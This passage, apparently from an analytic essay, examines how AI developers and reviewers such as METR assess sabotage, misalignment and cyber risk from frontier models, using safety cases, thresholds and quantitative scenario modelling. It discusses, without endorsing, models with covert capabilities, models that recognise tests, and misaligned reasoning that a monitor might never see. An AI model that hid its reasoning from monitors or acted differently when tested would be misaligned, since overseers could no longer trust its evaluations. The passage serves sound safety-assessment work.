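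The report acknowledges four limitations. Models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly with scale, they may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, and context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. All four concern how large the listed terms are, and none addresses the objection that harm might come through a pathway that isn't on the list.

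### What METR accepted and disputed

METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of these reports. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low. The main dispute was over "instinctual" misaligned reasoning, which a model would not need to spell out, so a monitor might never see it.

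In March 2026, METR reviewed two versions of a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. That report was nearly identical to that section of the February risk report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

METR was more critical of the February section on automated research, which relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that the section did not adequately support its rating. The survey gave little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR still accepted the "very low" rating because of later evidence.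 A rating can turn out to be reasonable even when the published argument doesn't justify it, but a safety case also needs the justification.

The August section on misalignment, which contains the sum, received a narrower review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Reviewers with this access can check whether the ratings follow from the evidence as Anthropic describes it, but not the evidence itself.

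METR had much more access for its next review, including extensive non-public data. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of automation. Anthropic believed they had not. Model 2 scored 62.8% on one of Anthropic's tests, which asks models to diagnose problems its researchers had solved, while Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. METR and Anthropic could agree about the risk despite this disagreement because the threshold measures the speed of research, not the probability of harm.

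### Thresholds and arguments from inability

OpenAI also relies on thresholds. In a framework explaining how its practices fit new legal requirements, OpenAI (2026) states that its Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks. The 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework defines levels of dangerous ability in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. OpenAI can therefore decide about each area separately, without estimating the total risk. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines describe safety cases as an aspiration.

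The safety case template on cyberattacks by Goemans and colleagues, which researchers at the UK AI Security Institute helped write, instead starts with several ways a model could help attackers cause more harm. For each one, the developer chooses proxy tasks, which are test problems that a model should solve if it could provide that kind of help. If the model fails them even with good tools and enough attempts, the developer argues that it can't provide the help.

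An argument from inability avoids the problem of adding many small risks. If a model can't contribute to any of the listed attacks, every term is zero and so is the sum, however long the list is. The argument still depends on the list covering the relevant attacks and on tests that bring out the model's full abilities. It also stops working once models succeed at the tested tasks. Anthropic described the cyber abilities of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the strongest of any models it had released, and earlier Claude models had already broken into real organizations during tests. Developers of such models have to argue from safeguards instead, and safeguards fail at some rate above zero.

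### Putting numbers on scenarios

Some researchers outside the leading companies do estimate the terms numerically. In December 2025, Malcolm Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, published a method for modelling AI risk quantitatively. They describe a scenario, break it into measurable quantities and estimate its risk without AI. They then choose indicators such as benchmark scores, ask experts how a given score would change each quantity, and combine the answers into an estimate of harm. In a companion study, they applied this method to nine cyberattack scenarios.

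The following example has the same structure but uses invented numbers. Suppose 50 criminal groups each attack 20 companies a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and a successful attack costs the victim $2 million. The expected damage without AI is

50 × 20 × 0.05 × $2 million = $100 million a year.

Experts then estimate that a model with a certain benchmark score would raise the number of groups to 60, the attacks per group to 30 and the success rate to 7%, which gives

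60 × 30 × 0.07 × $2 million = $252 million a year.

The model therefore adds $152 million a year in expected damage. No single quantity rose by more than half, but together the increases multiplied the expected damage by 2.5. The success rate is itself a product of the chances of completing each step of an attack. If an attack has five steps, and the chance of completing each step after the previous ones rises from 55% to 59%, the chance of completing all five rises from 5% to about 7%.

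Experts are uncertain about all these quantities, so they give ranges. A computer then repeatedly draws a value for each quantity from its range and calculates the resulting damage. The results might show, for instance, a 5% chance that the damage in one scenario exceeds $600 million.

The expected damage from nine scenarios can be added up if the scenarios don't overlap, but upper limits on the damage in each scenario need the same correction as test limits on several failure events. If the damage in each scenario has a 5% chance of exceeding its limit, the union bound guarantees only that the total has at most a 45% chance of exceeding the sum of the nine limits. To lower that bound to 5%, each limit would need to have only about a 0.56% chance of being exceeded.

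These figures are more informative than "low", because a critic can dispute a particular quantity and recalculate the result. But they are not bounds on the probabilities of failure events, because the ranges are expert judgments and nobody has much data on how well a benchmark score predicts the behaviour of criminals. The method would be harder to apply to sabotage by a misaligned model, since there is no record of such attacks to use as a baseline.

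### What the law requires

The main laws on frontier models in California and the European Union don't require developers to calculate a total probability of failure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. It sets numerical thresholds for the severity of a catastrophe, which are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage from one incident, but for probability it requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". Anthropic (2026) uses the same phrase in its proposal for further legislation.

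The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The accompanying voluntary code of practice calls for estimates of both probability and severity, but these can be qualitative, such as "moderate".
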